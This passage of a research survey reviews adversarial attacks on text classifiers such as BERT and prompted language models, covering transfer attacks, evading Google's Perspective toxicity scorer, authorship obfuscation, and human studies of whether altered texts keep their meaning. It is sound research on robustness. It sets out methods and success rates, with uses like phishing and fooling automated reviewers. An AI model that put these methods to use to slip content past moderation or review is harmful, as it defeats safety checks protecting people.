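### Why many altered texts do not transfer

The simplest transfer attack takes examples that fooled one model and submits them to another.

Jin and colleagues tested whether TextFooler's examples transfer between models. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, compared with 90.9% of unaltered reviews. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, compared with 89.2% of unaltered reviews. The examples transferred better on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs for natural language inference, where accuracy on them was between 49% and 68%.

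TextFooler's stopping rule probably contributes to this. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes and chooses the mildest edit that changes it, so its examples lie just across the first model's decision boundary. A second model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify them correctly.

DeepWordBug's examples transferred much better in Gao and colleagues' tests, lowering other models' accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. But all the models were word-level LSTMs that differed only in their embeddings and in whether they processed text in one direction or both. Each of them treats a misspelt word as "unknown", so the misspelling has the same effect on all of them, and only the choice of important words has to transfer. The tests don't show whether the misspellings would also fool a model that takes characters or pieces of words as input.

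### Borrowing GPT-2's gradients

GBDA is convenient for transfer attacks because it optimises a table of token probabilities, from which an attacker can sample many altered versions of the same text. Guo and colleagues optimised the table using the gradients of a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task as the target, a different classifier. They then sampled up to 1,000 texts and submitted them to the target until one changed the label. The target only has to return labels, since the attacker uses them only to decide when to stop.

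| Target | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 |
| BERT | Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 |
| BERT | IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 |
| ALBERT | AG News | 94.7% | 7.5% | 84 |
| RoBERTa | AG News | 94.7% | 10.7% | 130 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 95.2% | 17.4% | 205 |
| XLNet | IMDB | 93.8% | 12.1% | 149 |

One table per text was enough to attack ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which are transformers related to BERT, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the optimisation for each target.

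The average number of queries rises with the share of texts that resisted the attack, which suggests that the averages include failures, at 1,000 queries each. If so, failures account for about 90 of the average 107 queries on AG News, and a successful attack on BERT took only about 20. Texts were then either easy to attack successfully or nearly impossible, and drawing more samples would not have helped much.

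These attacks still use feedback from the target model. The success rate would be lower with one submission instead of 1,000, but Guo and colleagues don't report by how much. They found that a weaker penalty on changes of meaning made the examples transfer better, just as larger changes did for adversarial images.

### Searching on several substitutes at once

Edits that fool several different substitute models are more likely to exploit something the target shares with them. Gradients are hard to combine across models with different tokenisers, because these models split the same text into different tokens. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the substitutes' scores.

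SEP-Attack combines the scores of four substitutes into a weighted sum. Nobody can tell in advance which substitute most resembles the target, so the attack uses four sets of weights, chosen to differ from one another. For each set, it works as follows:

1. Rank the words by how much deleting each one lowers the combined lead of the correct class.
2. Replace words in roughly that order, each with the synonym that lowers the lead most, until the text has passed a distance of 0.20 from the original, which appears to mean a fifth of its words.
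3. Put back original words one at a time, always choosing the one whose return helps the correct class least, until the distance is below 0.15.
4. Repeat the procedure up to ten times and save each result.

From these results, the attack selects ten texts whose close variants also have a low lead, on the theory that these texts don't depend on a quirk of the substitutes. The attacker submits all ten to the target and succeeds if any of them causes an error.

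Liu and colleagues compared SEP-Attack with attacks that could send 100 queries to the target. The table gives attack success rates against BERT. The substitutes were ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. MR is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Attack | Queries allowed | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on the target | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
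| BBA on the target | 100 | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| TextFooler on substitutes | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

TextFooler performs poorly largely because it is limited to 100 queries. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler runs out of queries before it finishes ranking the words. BBA uses its queries better because it trains a substitute model on the target's outputs and uses that model to guide what it tries next.

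SEP-Attack succeeds more often on longer texts, probably because its limit on changed words is a share of the total. If the limit of 0.15 means 15% of the words, the attack can change three words in a 20-word sentence and 32 in a 215-word review. TextFooler, which had no limit on queries, needed to change only 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews.

The two most elaborate parts of the method contribute little. On AG News, random weights lowered the success rate only from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection lowered it to 58.4%. Replacing fewer words before putting some back mattered more, as the rate fell to 50.2% when the first limit was 0.175 instead of 0.20. The final selection probably made little difference on Yelp either, where the rate was 92.7% without it and the main results put the full attack at 93.0%. One table lists 99.1% for the full attack on Yelp, but this is probably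 a copying error, since 99.1% is the main result for IMDB.

The substitutes in these tests were trained on the same datasets as the targets, which is the most favourable case for transfer. Liu and colleagues also attacked general language models prompted to classify texts (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, none of them recent). The success rates were 32% to 42% on AG News and 64% to 73% on Yelp, well below those for BERT. On 100 Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba's commercial sentiment service and 75.3% of the time against Google's.

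### Hiding an author from an unknown classifier

Writers who want to stay anonymous face the same problem as someone attacking a classifier they can't query. They can test their edits on their own authorship classifier, but whoever tries to identify them may use a different one. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) distinguishes such writers by how closely their classifier matches the one they must evade. A writer whose classifier is identical is in the same position as one who can query the classifier they must evade.

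*Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much less effective an attack is when the classifier used to build it differs from the one it targets. The attack was Mutant-X, a program that repeatedly replaces words and keeps the versions its internal classifier is least able to attribute to the true author. The documents were passages of about 500 words from groups of five authors. Mutant-X normally stops once its internal classifier is wrong, but the study ran it for all its rounds because stopping at the first success reduces transfer to other classifiers.

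They tried three internal classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates authors by weighted sums of style features; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; and an ensemble of ten SVMs, each with one vote and 30 randomly chosen style features. The last column of the table gives the METEOR score, which measures similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Internal classifier | Errors by the same kind of classifier | Average errors by ten others | Similarity |
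|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% | 10.7% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 28.2% | 21.1% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 71.9% | 34.6% | 0.36 |

The 93.7% success rate against the SVM comes from testing the edits on the same classifier that guided them. Against a random forest, the same edits worked 1.6% of the time. They also failed against another SVM, from an authorship program called JGAAP, which misclassified only 5.0% of the documents. That SVM used different features and a different mathematical form. Edits guided by the random forest worked on only 28.2% of documents when tested against a random forest retrained on the same data with different random choices.

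Haroon and colleagues traced this to the features each classifier relies on. The SVM gave most weight to words such as "by", "and" and "was", while the random forest depended more on the frequency of spaces and of the letter "a". Edits that change the features one classifier relies on can leave the other's unchanged. Training each member of the ensemble on a few random features prevents a handful of strong features from determining all the edits.

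The ensemble did best against unfamiliar classifiers, though its average includes 61.0% against the single SVM, which is closely related to it. Its edits also changed the text more, as shown by the lower similarity score. Unexpectedly, ensembles whose members disagreed more produced edits that transferred less well. Haroon and colleagues think disagreement makes the ensemble's confidence a poor guide for Mutant-X, so diversity among substitutes may help only if their combined score remains informative.

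### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

A transfer attack usually repeats its search for every new text. Gil and colleagues avoided this by training a network to predict the result of the search, a process known as distillation. Their attack, DistFlip, needs no gradient when it alters a text, but producing its training data requires full access to a substitute model.

The substitute was the toxic-comment classifier on which they had measured HotFlip's beam search. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier put each one's probability of being toxic below 0.15. Every swap became a training example. If HotFlip turned "idiot" into "idjot", the example would consist of the comment before the swap, the position of the second "i" and the letter "j". This produced between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on the version of HotFlip. They then trained a recurrent network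 to read a comment and predict the position and the new character.

The best version of DistFlip, trained on the HotFlip search that tests its candidates, took 12 milliseconds per swap. A complete attack took 19 times as long with HotFlip at a beam width of 5, 39 times as long at a width of 10, and 108 times as long with the search DistFlip had learned from. DistFlip needed 5.05 swaps per comment on average, and HotFlip at a width of 10 needed 4.5. Without comments that are mostly repeated profanities, DistFlip needed 1.88 swaps and HotFlip 2.16. Random swapping needed 24.57 on these comments, so DistFlip had learned much about where the classifier was weak.

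Gil and colleagues then altered 136 toxic comments until the substitute no longer classified them as toxic, and submitted them to Perspective, the Google and Jigsaw service. An average of 5.0 swaps lowered the average toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.67. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, and 42% of the comments lost that label, though some only became "uncertain" (0.3 to 0.7). In one example from another version of DistFlip, changing "die" to "dke" lowered a comment's score from 0.82 to 0.32.

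The attack used no feedback from Perspective, so the 42% rate measures transfer alone, unlike rates that allow ten or a thousand attempts. Conditions favoured transfer, however, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had released the comments used to train the substitute, and Perspective may have been trained on similar ones. Gil and colleagues didn't submit HotFlip's examples to Perspective, so we can't tell whether imitating HotFlip made the attack transfer better or worse.

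### Access and queries

The attacks place very different demands on the target:

| Attack | What the target must return | What else the attacker needs | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Scores | – | One or two per word |
| TextFooler | Scores | Synonym embeddings and a sentence encoder | 60 to 4,403 on average against BERT, depending on the dataset |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | A masked language model | 19 to 454 on average, depending on the dataset |
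| Charmer | Scores | – | Two per character, plus n times the alphabet, for each edit |
| GBDA by transfer | Labels | A substitute's gradients and similar training data | Up to 1,000 |
| SEP-Attack | Labels | Four substitutes' scores and similar training data | Up to 10 |
| DistFlip | Nothing | A substitute's gradients and similar training data | None |

The first four attacks, as they stand, fail against a service that returns only labels. In "The plot drags badly", all four removals leave the label at "negative", so every word appears equally unimportant. Other query-based attacks need only labels. LeapAttack, for instance, estimates where the decision boundary lies and gradually moves its examples closer to it. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 queries per text, it fooled BERT on 30.4% of AG News texts, compared with 18.8% for TextFooler, which used the scores. At that query budget,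 hiding the scores would have protected the classifier less than limiting the number of queries.

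## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack success rate counts every changed label as an error by the classifier. This is fair only if a reader would still give the altered text its original label. Most experiments rely on automatic limits instead of asking readers.

For images, the perturbation budget can limit how much an attack changes what a person sees. If no pixel may change by more than a small ε, every image within the budget looks almost the same to a person. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that this idea has no clear counterpart in text, because two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Look-alike and invisible characters are exceptions, but a reader can see even the smallest edit to ordinary letters and words. Even a budget of one word, the smallest that allows any word-level attack,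 lets an attacker reverse the meaning by inserting "not".

### Automatic substitutes for a reader

Edit distance is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "this film is good" to "this film is not good" takes four edits, counting the extra space, while changing it to "this movie is good" takes five. A limit of four edits would therefore allow the change that reverses the meaning but exclude the synonym.

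Attacks that replace words often require the old and new words to have similar embeddings. TextFooler does this, but it still changed a reviewer's question about why a romance is "impossible" into one about why it is "conceivable". Its part-of-speech check excludes some ungrammatical swaps but does little to preserve meaning. In another of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", even though every new word is the same part of speech as the one it replaced.

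A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the attack rejects an altered text whose vector is too far from the original's. This check is known to handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual scale for sentence similarity gives 0 to texts on different topics, so it mainly measures whether two texts share a topic, and adding "not" leaves the topic unchanged. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models on edits that change the meaning. Replacing a word with its antonym accounted for 31% of the models' confusions, negating the sentence for 29%, and replacing a word with a more general one for about 9%.

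Encoders can also score similarity too low, especially for misspelt texts. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests against BERT on AG News, DeepWordBug's misspelt texts had an average similarity of 0.78 to the originals, although they differed by only about 12 character edits. Texts altered by BAE-R, which replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model, differed by 15 edits and scored 0.97.

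Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so low perplexity indicates fluent writing. It doesn't measure whether an edit preserves meaning. A typo that any reader can correct raises perplexity, while changing "this film is good" to "this film is not good" reverses the meaning and leaves the sentence fluent.

Evaluators sometimes combine several of these measures. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses a score called BODEGA, which multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the label changed, how similar the texts are in meaning according to a trained model, and how similar they are in characters. An altered text therefore needs high values on all three to score highly. Adding "not" changes few characters, so only the meaning score can penalize the change in meaning.

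A newer option is to have a large language model judge how similar the two texts are. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) does this when comparing factual claims, partly because embedding scores handle negation poorly, but describes it only as a potential improvement.

### What readers made of the altered texts

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether HotFlip's character edits also misled people. They took 600 AG News texts, 150 from each class, that their classifier had labelled correctly, and altered 300 of them until the classifier mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers then labelled each text. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the edits barely affected their accuracy.

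This is good evidence that light misspelling keeps the label, but weaker evidence that it keeps the meaning, because a reader can recognise a sports story even if one of its facts has become illegible. The study covered only character edits, so the evidence doesn't extend to HotFlip's word swaps. Heavier misspelling does more harm. Liu and colleagues' word-piece attack lowered readers' accuracy by almost ten points.

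Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers had proposed 4, meaning "agree", as the minimum for a valid example. For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 texts that had fooled a classifier. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Texts from GeneticAttack, which also replaces words with synonyms but searches by repeatedly combining and selecting altered texts, averaged 2.70.

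Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Earlier studies that asked people about similarity therefore probably overstated how well their attacks preserved meaning.

They then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18 on short film reviews, from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp, but the attack succeeded far less often. Automatic checks can therefore work reasonably well on average if people's ratings set the thresholds. However, these ratings are averages over people who often disagreed. Even under the stricter limits, an average of only 5.6 out of 10 raters chose the most common answer for a text.

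The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested 378 people on reviews of up to 50 words that nine word-replacement attacks had altered to fool sentiment classifiers. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts without knowing which were which, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Participants later compared altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

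| Attack | Original label chosen | Alteration suspected | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
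| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that participants would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

Results for individual attacks varied widely around the average. Readers chose the original label about as often as for unaltered texts with four of the attacks, but did little better than guessing with BAE and CLARE. Both take their replacements from a masked language model, which can suggest words that fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. In most sentences about films, for example, "bad" fits as well as "good". BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than those of most other attacks but changed readers' verdicts most often, while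 Kuleshov's did the reverse. Despite BAE's effect on readers' verdicts, its BAE-R version scored 0.97 for sentence similarity on AG News, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ.

The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave a text its original label, but altering more words made texts less clear and more suspicious. On this evidence, a limit on altered words does more to make an attack less noticeable than to preserve the label. Participants saw equal numbers of texts at each level of alteration, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so the averages may not match what the attacks normally produce.

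### The 56.5% figure for TextGrad

In *TextGrad*'s evaluation, four annotators labelled altered film-review sentences as positive or negative without seeing the originals. The sentences came from 100 originals on which both TextGrad and BAE-R had succeeded. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE-R's. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite this evaluation as finding that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks change the meaning of the sentence, but the annotators did not judge whether the meaning had changed. The 56.5% is the rate at which they disagreed with the original label.

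Disagreement about the label is different from a change of meaning, since a sentence can change its meaning and remain negative, and an annotator can misread a sentence that hasn't changed. But the figure is arguably more damaging to the attack than the citation suggests, because the annotators judged the classifier right more often than not. There were only two labels, and the classifier had switched to the other one on every text, so an annotator who rejected the original label was agreeing with the classifier.

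TextGrad used several of the automatic checks. It replaced only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it excluded known antonyms as replacements. When the target was BERT, TextGrad's texts also had the lowest perplexity of the eight attacks compared on these reviews. *TextGrad* calls its human evaluation preliminary and gives no result for unaltered sentences. Some disagreement would occur even with ordinary synonyms. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labelled reviews before and after a synonym swap. They kept the same sentiment label for 85% of the original reviews and 71% of the reviews an attack had already altered.

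*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a worse result. Human judges found that only 7% of its attack's texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical, although the automatic scores had been favourable. A possible explanation given in the paper is that the attack's masked language model supplied antonyms and that deleting words broke the grammar. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking task, where a single word can change the claim, and 96% of them targeted an adversarially trained classifier. Such a classifier may have required heavier edits, so the figures probably don't represent the attack's results on ordinary classifiers.

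### Kept meaning and unnoticed change

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call an adversarial example imperceptible if it neither changes a person's prediction nor makes the person suspect an attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the first requirement validity and the second naturalness. The definition of an adversarial example used here includes only validity.

Which changes in meaning matter depends on what the classifier is for. When HotFlip changed "good" to "terrific" in the "Enigma" review, it strengthened the praise for the film's title, which changed the meaning a little. The overall verdict stayed negative, so the result is still an adversarial example for a sentiment classifier. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack that replaced "Congress" with "Senate" in a news text. A reader would still assign the same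 topic, but the text now states a different fact. It can count as an adversarial example against a topic classifier, but not against a fact-checker if the change makes a true claim false.

An edit can also keep a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect. An adversarial edit must therefore preserve the label a person would give the text, which keeping the meaning usually does, but not always.

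A misspelling such as "mooP" for "mood" satisfies the definition because everyone can read it, although everyone also notices it. Readers who notice a mistake don't necessarily suspect an attack. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 73.0% of the altered texts in which they saw no grammar errors, but only 44.6% of those in which they saw some. They may have taken errors as a sign of a human writer. The texts contained replaced words, not typos, so this is only weak evidence of how people would react to misspellings.

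An invisible character meets both requirements for a human reader, but a program that checks the character codes can still find it.

Which requirement matters depends on the use:

- A spammer who writes "vi@gra" needs buyers to understand the offer and doesn't mind if they notice the spelling.
- A person who uploads an illegal copy of a document can alter it openly, because, as Morris and colleagues point out, the readers want the content and don't care about the changes.
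- A phishing email or a fake news story has to keep its message and also look normal, since odd wording may put the victim off.
- A student who disguises a plagiarised essay needs text that looks unaltered to the marker and contains no strange grammar.
- A researcher who tests a classifier or creates training examples needs the original label to remain correct. Whether people notice the edits matters only if the test is meant to imitate an attacker who must also deceive them.

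Altered research papers belong in the same category as the phishing email if their authors want to influence an automated reviewer without alerting human ones. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) asked people with experience of academic writing to identify altered papers, then told them about the attack and asked them to find the altered paragraph. Synonym swaps were hard to spot even after this warning. Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues did better, finding 52% of the altered words when they knew how many there were, but they had at most 50 words to search.

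## How much access to gradients adds

An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can do everything that a less informed attacker can. They can run a query-based attack such as TextFooler or Charmer on their own copy, with no limit on queries, or apply a fixed rule without looking at the model. The best white-box attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the best attack of any other kind, as long as all of them may make the same edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly argue that white-box attacks are worth studying because complete knowledge of the model allows worst-case attacks, which can reveal much larger vulnerabilities.

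To state the argument exactly, let S(x) be the set of altered versions of text x that the budget and the other conditions allow. Then, for any attack,

attack success rate ≤ share of texts x for which S(x) contains at least one adversarial example

When S(x) is small, the attacker can reach this limit without computing gradients. For example, a text of 200 characters has 13,800 versions with one character replaced, if the alphabet has 70 characters, and a computer can test them all. When S(x) is too large for that, every practical attack is a heuristic, and the gradient only helps the attacker choose which versions to test.

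The argument therefore applies to the best white-box attack, not to any particular gradient method. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, a gradient attack fools a classifier on 80, a query-based attack fools it on 90, and both fool it on 75. The query-based attack is stronger, but an attacker who has the model's parameters can run both and succeed on 95.

An attacker who has the model's parameters gets full scores and unlimited private queries as well as gradients. Most published comparisons let query-based attacks use hundreds or thousands of queries per text, so they measure what gradients add for someone who already has plenty of queries. A remote attacker may do much worse. TextFooler fooled BERT on 18.8% of AG News texts in a test that limited it to 100 queries, and on 79.0% in another test that used its default settings.

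### Choosing which words to replace

New attacks usually change both the search method and the limits on edits, so a higher success rate may only mean that the limits were looser. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by comparing search methods under the same limits. They attacked BERT and LSTM models trained on Yelp reviews and on film-review sentences, and a BERT model trained on SNLI sentence pairs. The substitutes came from one of three sources: neighbouring words in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms, HowNet (a database that describes words by their units of meaning) or WordNet (a database of synonyms and other word relations). Every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to stay above a similarity threshold.

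Several of the attacks differed only in the order in which they replaced words. Each took the words one at a time, tried the permitted substitutes on the model and kept the one that most reduced the probability of the correct class. The order came from the length of the gradient at each word, from the effect of masking or deleting the word, or from chance. These are the success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

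| Order of words | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Masking | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Random | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |

With embedding neighbours, the gradient did as well as masking and saved about 130 queries, because masking takes one query per word before the first replacement. With HowNet, masking had a success rate almost 15 percentage points higher than the gradient's.

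Across the 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, masking matched or beat the gradient 12 times. The gradient beat random order 12 times, tied once and lost twice. Compared with random order, the gradient raised the success rate by an average of 1.4 points and masking by 4.1. The gradient did worst against BERT on SNLI with HowNet substitutes, where it succeeded on 68.4% of texts, compared with 82.6% for random order and 85.1% for masking. One possible reason is that the gradient's length measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding, whereas masking a word, like replacing it, makes a large change.

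The order of replacement matters even though the attack may go through the whole text, because each replacement makes the text less similar to the original. An attack that starts with unimportant words may reach the similarity threshold before it gets to the important ones. It also makes more edits than necessary. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully using embedding neighbours, BERT changed its label after the attack had replaced 6.2% of the words in gradient order, 6.5% in masking order and 8.2% in random order.

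More searching helped much more than a better order did. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines them with the best ones found, succeeded on 47.2% of Yelp reviews with embedding neighbours. That is 14 percentage points more than with gradient ordering, but each success took an average of 20,279 queries. A beam search of width 8 succeeded on 42.7% with 5,546 queries and replaced only 3.2% of the words. Neither method uses a gradient, and someone with a private copy of the model can make that many queries.

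When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, gradient order and random order did better than masking and deletion at very low limits, because neither uses queries to rank the words. But an attacker who can compute gradients usually has the model's parameters, so they don't need to limit queries to avoid being blocked. Using fewer queries is more useful for generating a large number of examples, as in adversarial training.

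Lei and colleagues also used gradients mainly to save time. A plain greedy attack tests every permitted substitute and makes one replacement at a time. Their version picks several words by the length of the gradient, then looks for the best combination of substitutes. In a text with 100 replaceable words and five substitutes for each, the greedy attack tests nearly 1,500 versions to make three replacements. If their method picks three words, it has only 6³ − 1 = 215 combinations to test, including those that leave one or two of the words alone. Testing the words together also reveals replacements that work only in combination, which greedy search can miss. Lei and colleagues describe their method as more efficient than the plain greedy attack and comparably effective.

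One justification for using gradients to choose which words to change is the Gauss-Southwell rule from continuous optimisation. The rule changes the variable with the largest derivative, which is provably better than choosing a variable at random. The proof assumes that the variable can change by a small amount, which a word can't, and Yoo and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage over random choice is often small for words.

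### Choosing the replacements too

In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, the attack used gradients only to decide the order in which to replace words, and it chose the substitutes by testing them on the model. TextGrad uses gradients for both choices. In its best-known result, against BERT on SST-2 (the two-class version of SST), it could change at most 25% of the words and succeeded on 93.5% of the sentences. Four query-based attacks succeeded on 82.8% to 86.6%, and GBDA, the other gradient attack compared, on 85.7%.

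These attacks drew their substitutes from different sources, which could explain part of the gap. *TextGrad* also reports a better-controlled comparison of three attacks that take substitutes from the same masked language model. HotFlip relies on the gradient's estimate. Greedy search ranks the words by querying the model, then tests the substitutes on it. TextGrad recomputes the gradient many times and tests its final texts. Their success rates against BERT were as follows (MNLI, RTE and QNLI are tasks on pairs of texts):

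| Dataset | HotFlip | Greedy search | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.1% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| MNLI | 54.4% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| RTE | 45.5% | 60.7% | 71.9% |
| QNLI | 48.1% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| AG News | 49.3% | 60.4% | 74.5% |

On all five datasets, choosing swaps from a single gradient estimate of their effects worked much worse than testing them with queries, while combining repeated gradients with testing worked better than queries alone. TextGrad also beat greedy search on all five datasets when the target was RoBERTa or ALBERT. Across the 15 combinations of dataset and model, its lead ranged from 2.5 to 14.2 points and averaged 7.3.

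Some of this lead probably comes from a longer search. TextGrad takes 20 steps and computes gradients on 20 texts at each step, for a total of 400 forward and 400 backward passes, or about as much computation as 1,200 queries. It then draws 20 final texts and can start again up to ten times if they all fail. The query-based attacks could use up to 2,000 queries, but a greedy search through a short sentence runs out of substitutes to test long before that. For a sentence of 20 words, it needs about 20 queries to rank the words and at most 250 to test 50 substitutes for each of the five words it may change.

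PSO searches for longer than a single pass through the text, and it doesn't use gradients. In Yoo and colleagues' 15 combinations, its success rate averaged 8.2 points higher than that of masking followed by a single pass. That gain is about the same size as TextGrad's lead over greedy search, but the two comparisons used different datasets and substitutes, so it doesn't prove that PSO would catch up with TextGrad.

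TextGrad's lead over greedy search on SST-2 was largest when the attacks could change very few words. It succeeded on 31.6% of the sentences when it could change up to 5% of the words, compared with 18.0% for greedy search. With a limit of 30%, the rates were 95.8% and 90.1%. Choosing the positions and replacements together should help most when an attack has no edits to waste. But TextGrad applies its limit to the sum of the editing probabilities, so a single draw can contain too many edits. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy a limit of one edit, yet 24% of the draws will edit both positions. Unless TextGrad discards such draws, they give it an unfair advantage, especially when the limit is low.

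The query-based attack BBA did as well as TextGrad in one case, fooling BERT on 74.7% of AG News texts compared with TextGrad's 74.5%. BBA's texts were also more fluent as measured by a language model, with about half the perplexity. But on the same dataset, TextGrad's success rate was 9 points higher against RoBERTa and 30 points higher against ALBERT.

### Character edits with and without gradients

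Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with an attacker who tries random character changes on the classifier without access to its parameters. This attacker could replace a character with any other in the alphabet, not only with a neighbouring key as in an earlier study of typing errors. HotFlip did much more damage, even when both searched greedily. In a later experiment by Gil and colleagues, random swapping needed more than ten times as many swaps as HotFlip, excluding comments made up mostly of repeated profanities.

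Random changes are a weak baseline, though. An attacker who can query the model freely can measure the effect of every possible swap, and the best one will raise the loss at least as much as the one HotFlip selects. For that first swap, the gradient's only advantage is that it saves a great deal of time.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their query-based attack, Charmer, with both gradient attacks and other query-based ones. The targets were the same for all the attacks, as were the texts and the hardware. These are some of the results for BERT on AG News, where similarity is the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings before and after the attack:

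| Attack | Guided by | Success | Character edits | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Scores | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | Scores | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.86 | 49.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' word-piece attack | Gradients | 86.7% | 15.7 | 0.65 | 174.2 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 85.9% | 55.4 | 0.77 | 8.0 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
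| DeepWordBug | Scores | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| TextBugger | Not separated | 50.9% | 19.8 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 42.1% | 17.8 | 0.93 | 13.9 |

Charmer succeeded more often than TextGrad with far fewer character edits. Most of the difference in the number of edits arises because Charmer misspells words while TextGrad replaces whole tokens, and replacing one word with another can take five or ten character edits. Liu and colleagues' attack is more comparable to Charmer because it also misspells words, but it can use only the word pieces in BERT's vocabulary.

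TextBugger, an attack from 2019, has a white-box version that uses gradients to choose which words to edit and a black-box version that uses the classifier's scores. Comparing the two could show what gradients add, but the table has only one figure for TextBugger. That figure is also partly the result of edits that produce tokens BERT treats as unknown, which appeared in 47.6% of TextBugger's altered AG News texts and none of Charmer's.

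The most direct comparison is between Charmer and a gradient-based version of it that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built. It makes the same kinds of character edit as Charmer but chooses between them differently:

1. It converts each candidate sentence into embeddings and pads the shorter ones with zeros, because a misspelling can change the number of tokens.
2. It gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and feeds the weighted average of the embeddings to the model.
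3. It adjusts the weights by projected gradient steps to raise the loss.
4. It selects the candidate with the largest weight.

| Dataset | Gradient version | Charmer |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.9% (8.2 s) | 98.5% (8.7 s) |
| MNLI | 99.1% (0.9 s) | 100% (1.5 s) |
| QNLI | 81.2% (5.2 s) | 97.7% (9.2 s) |
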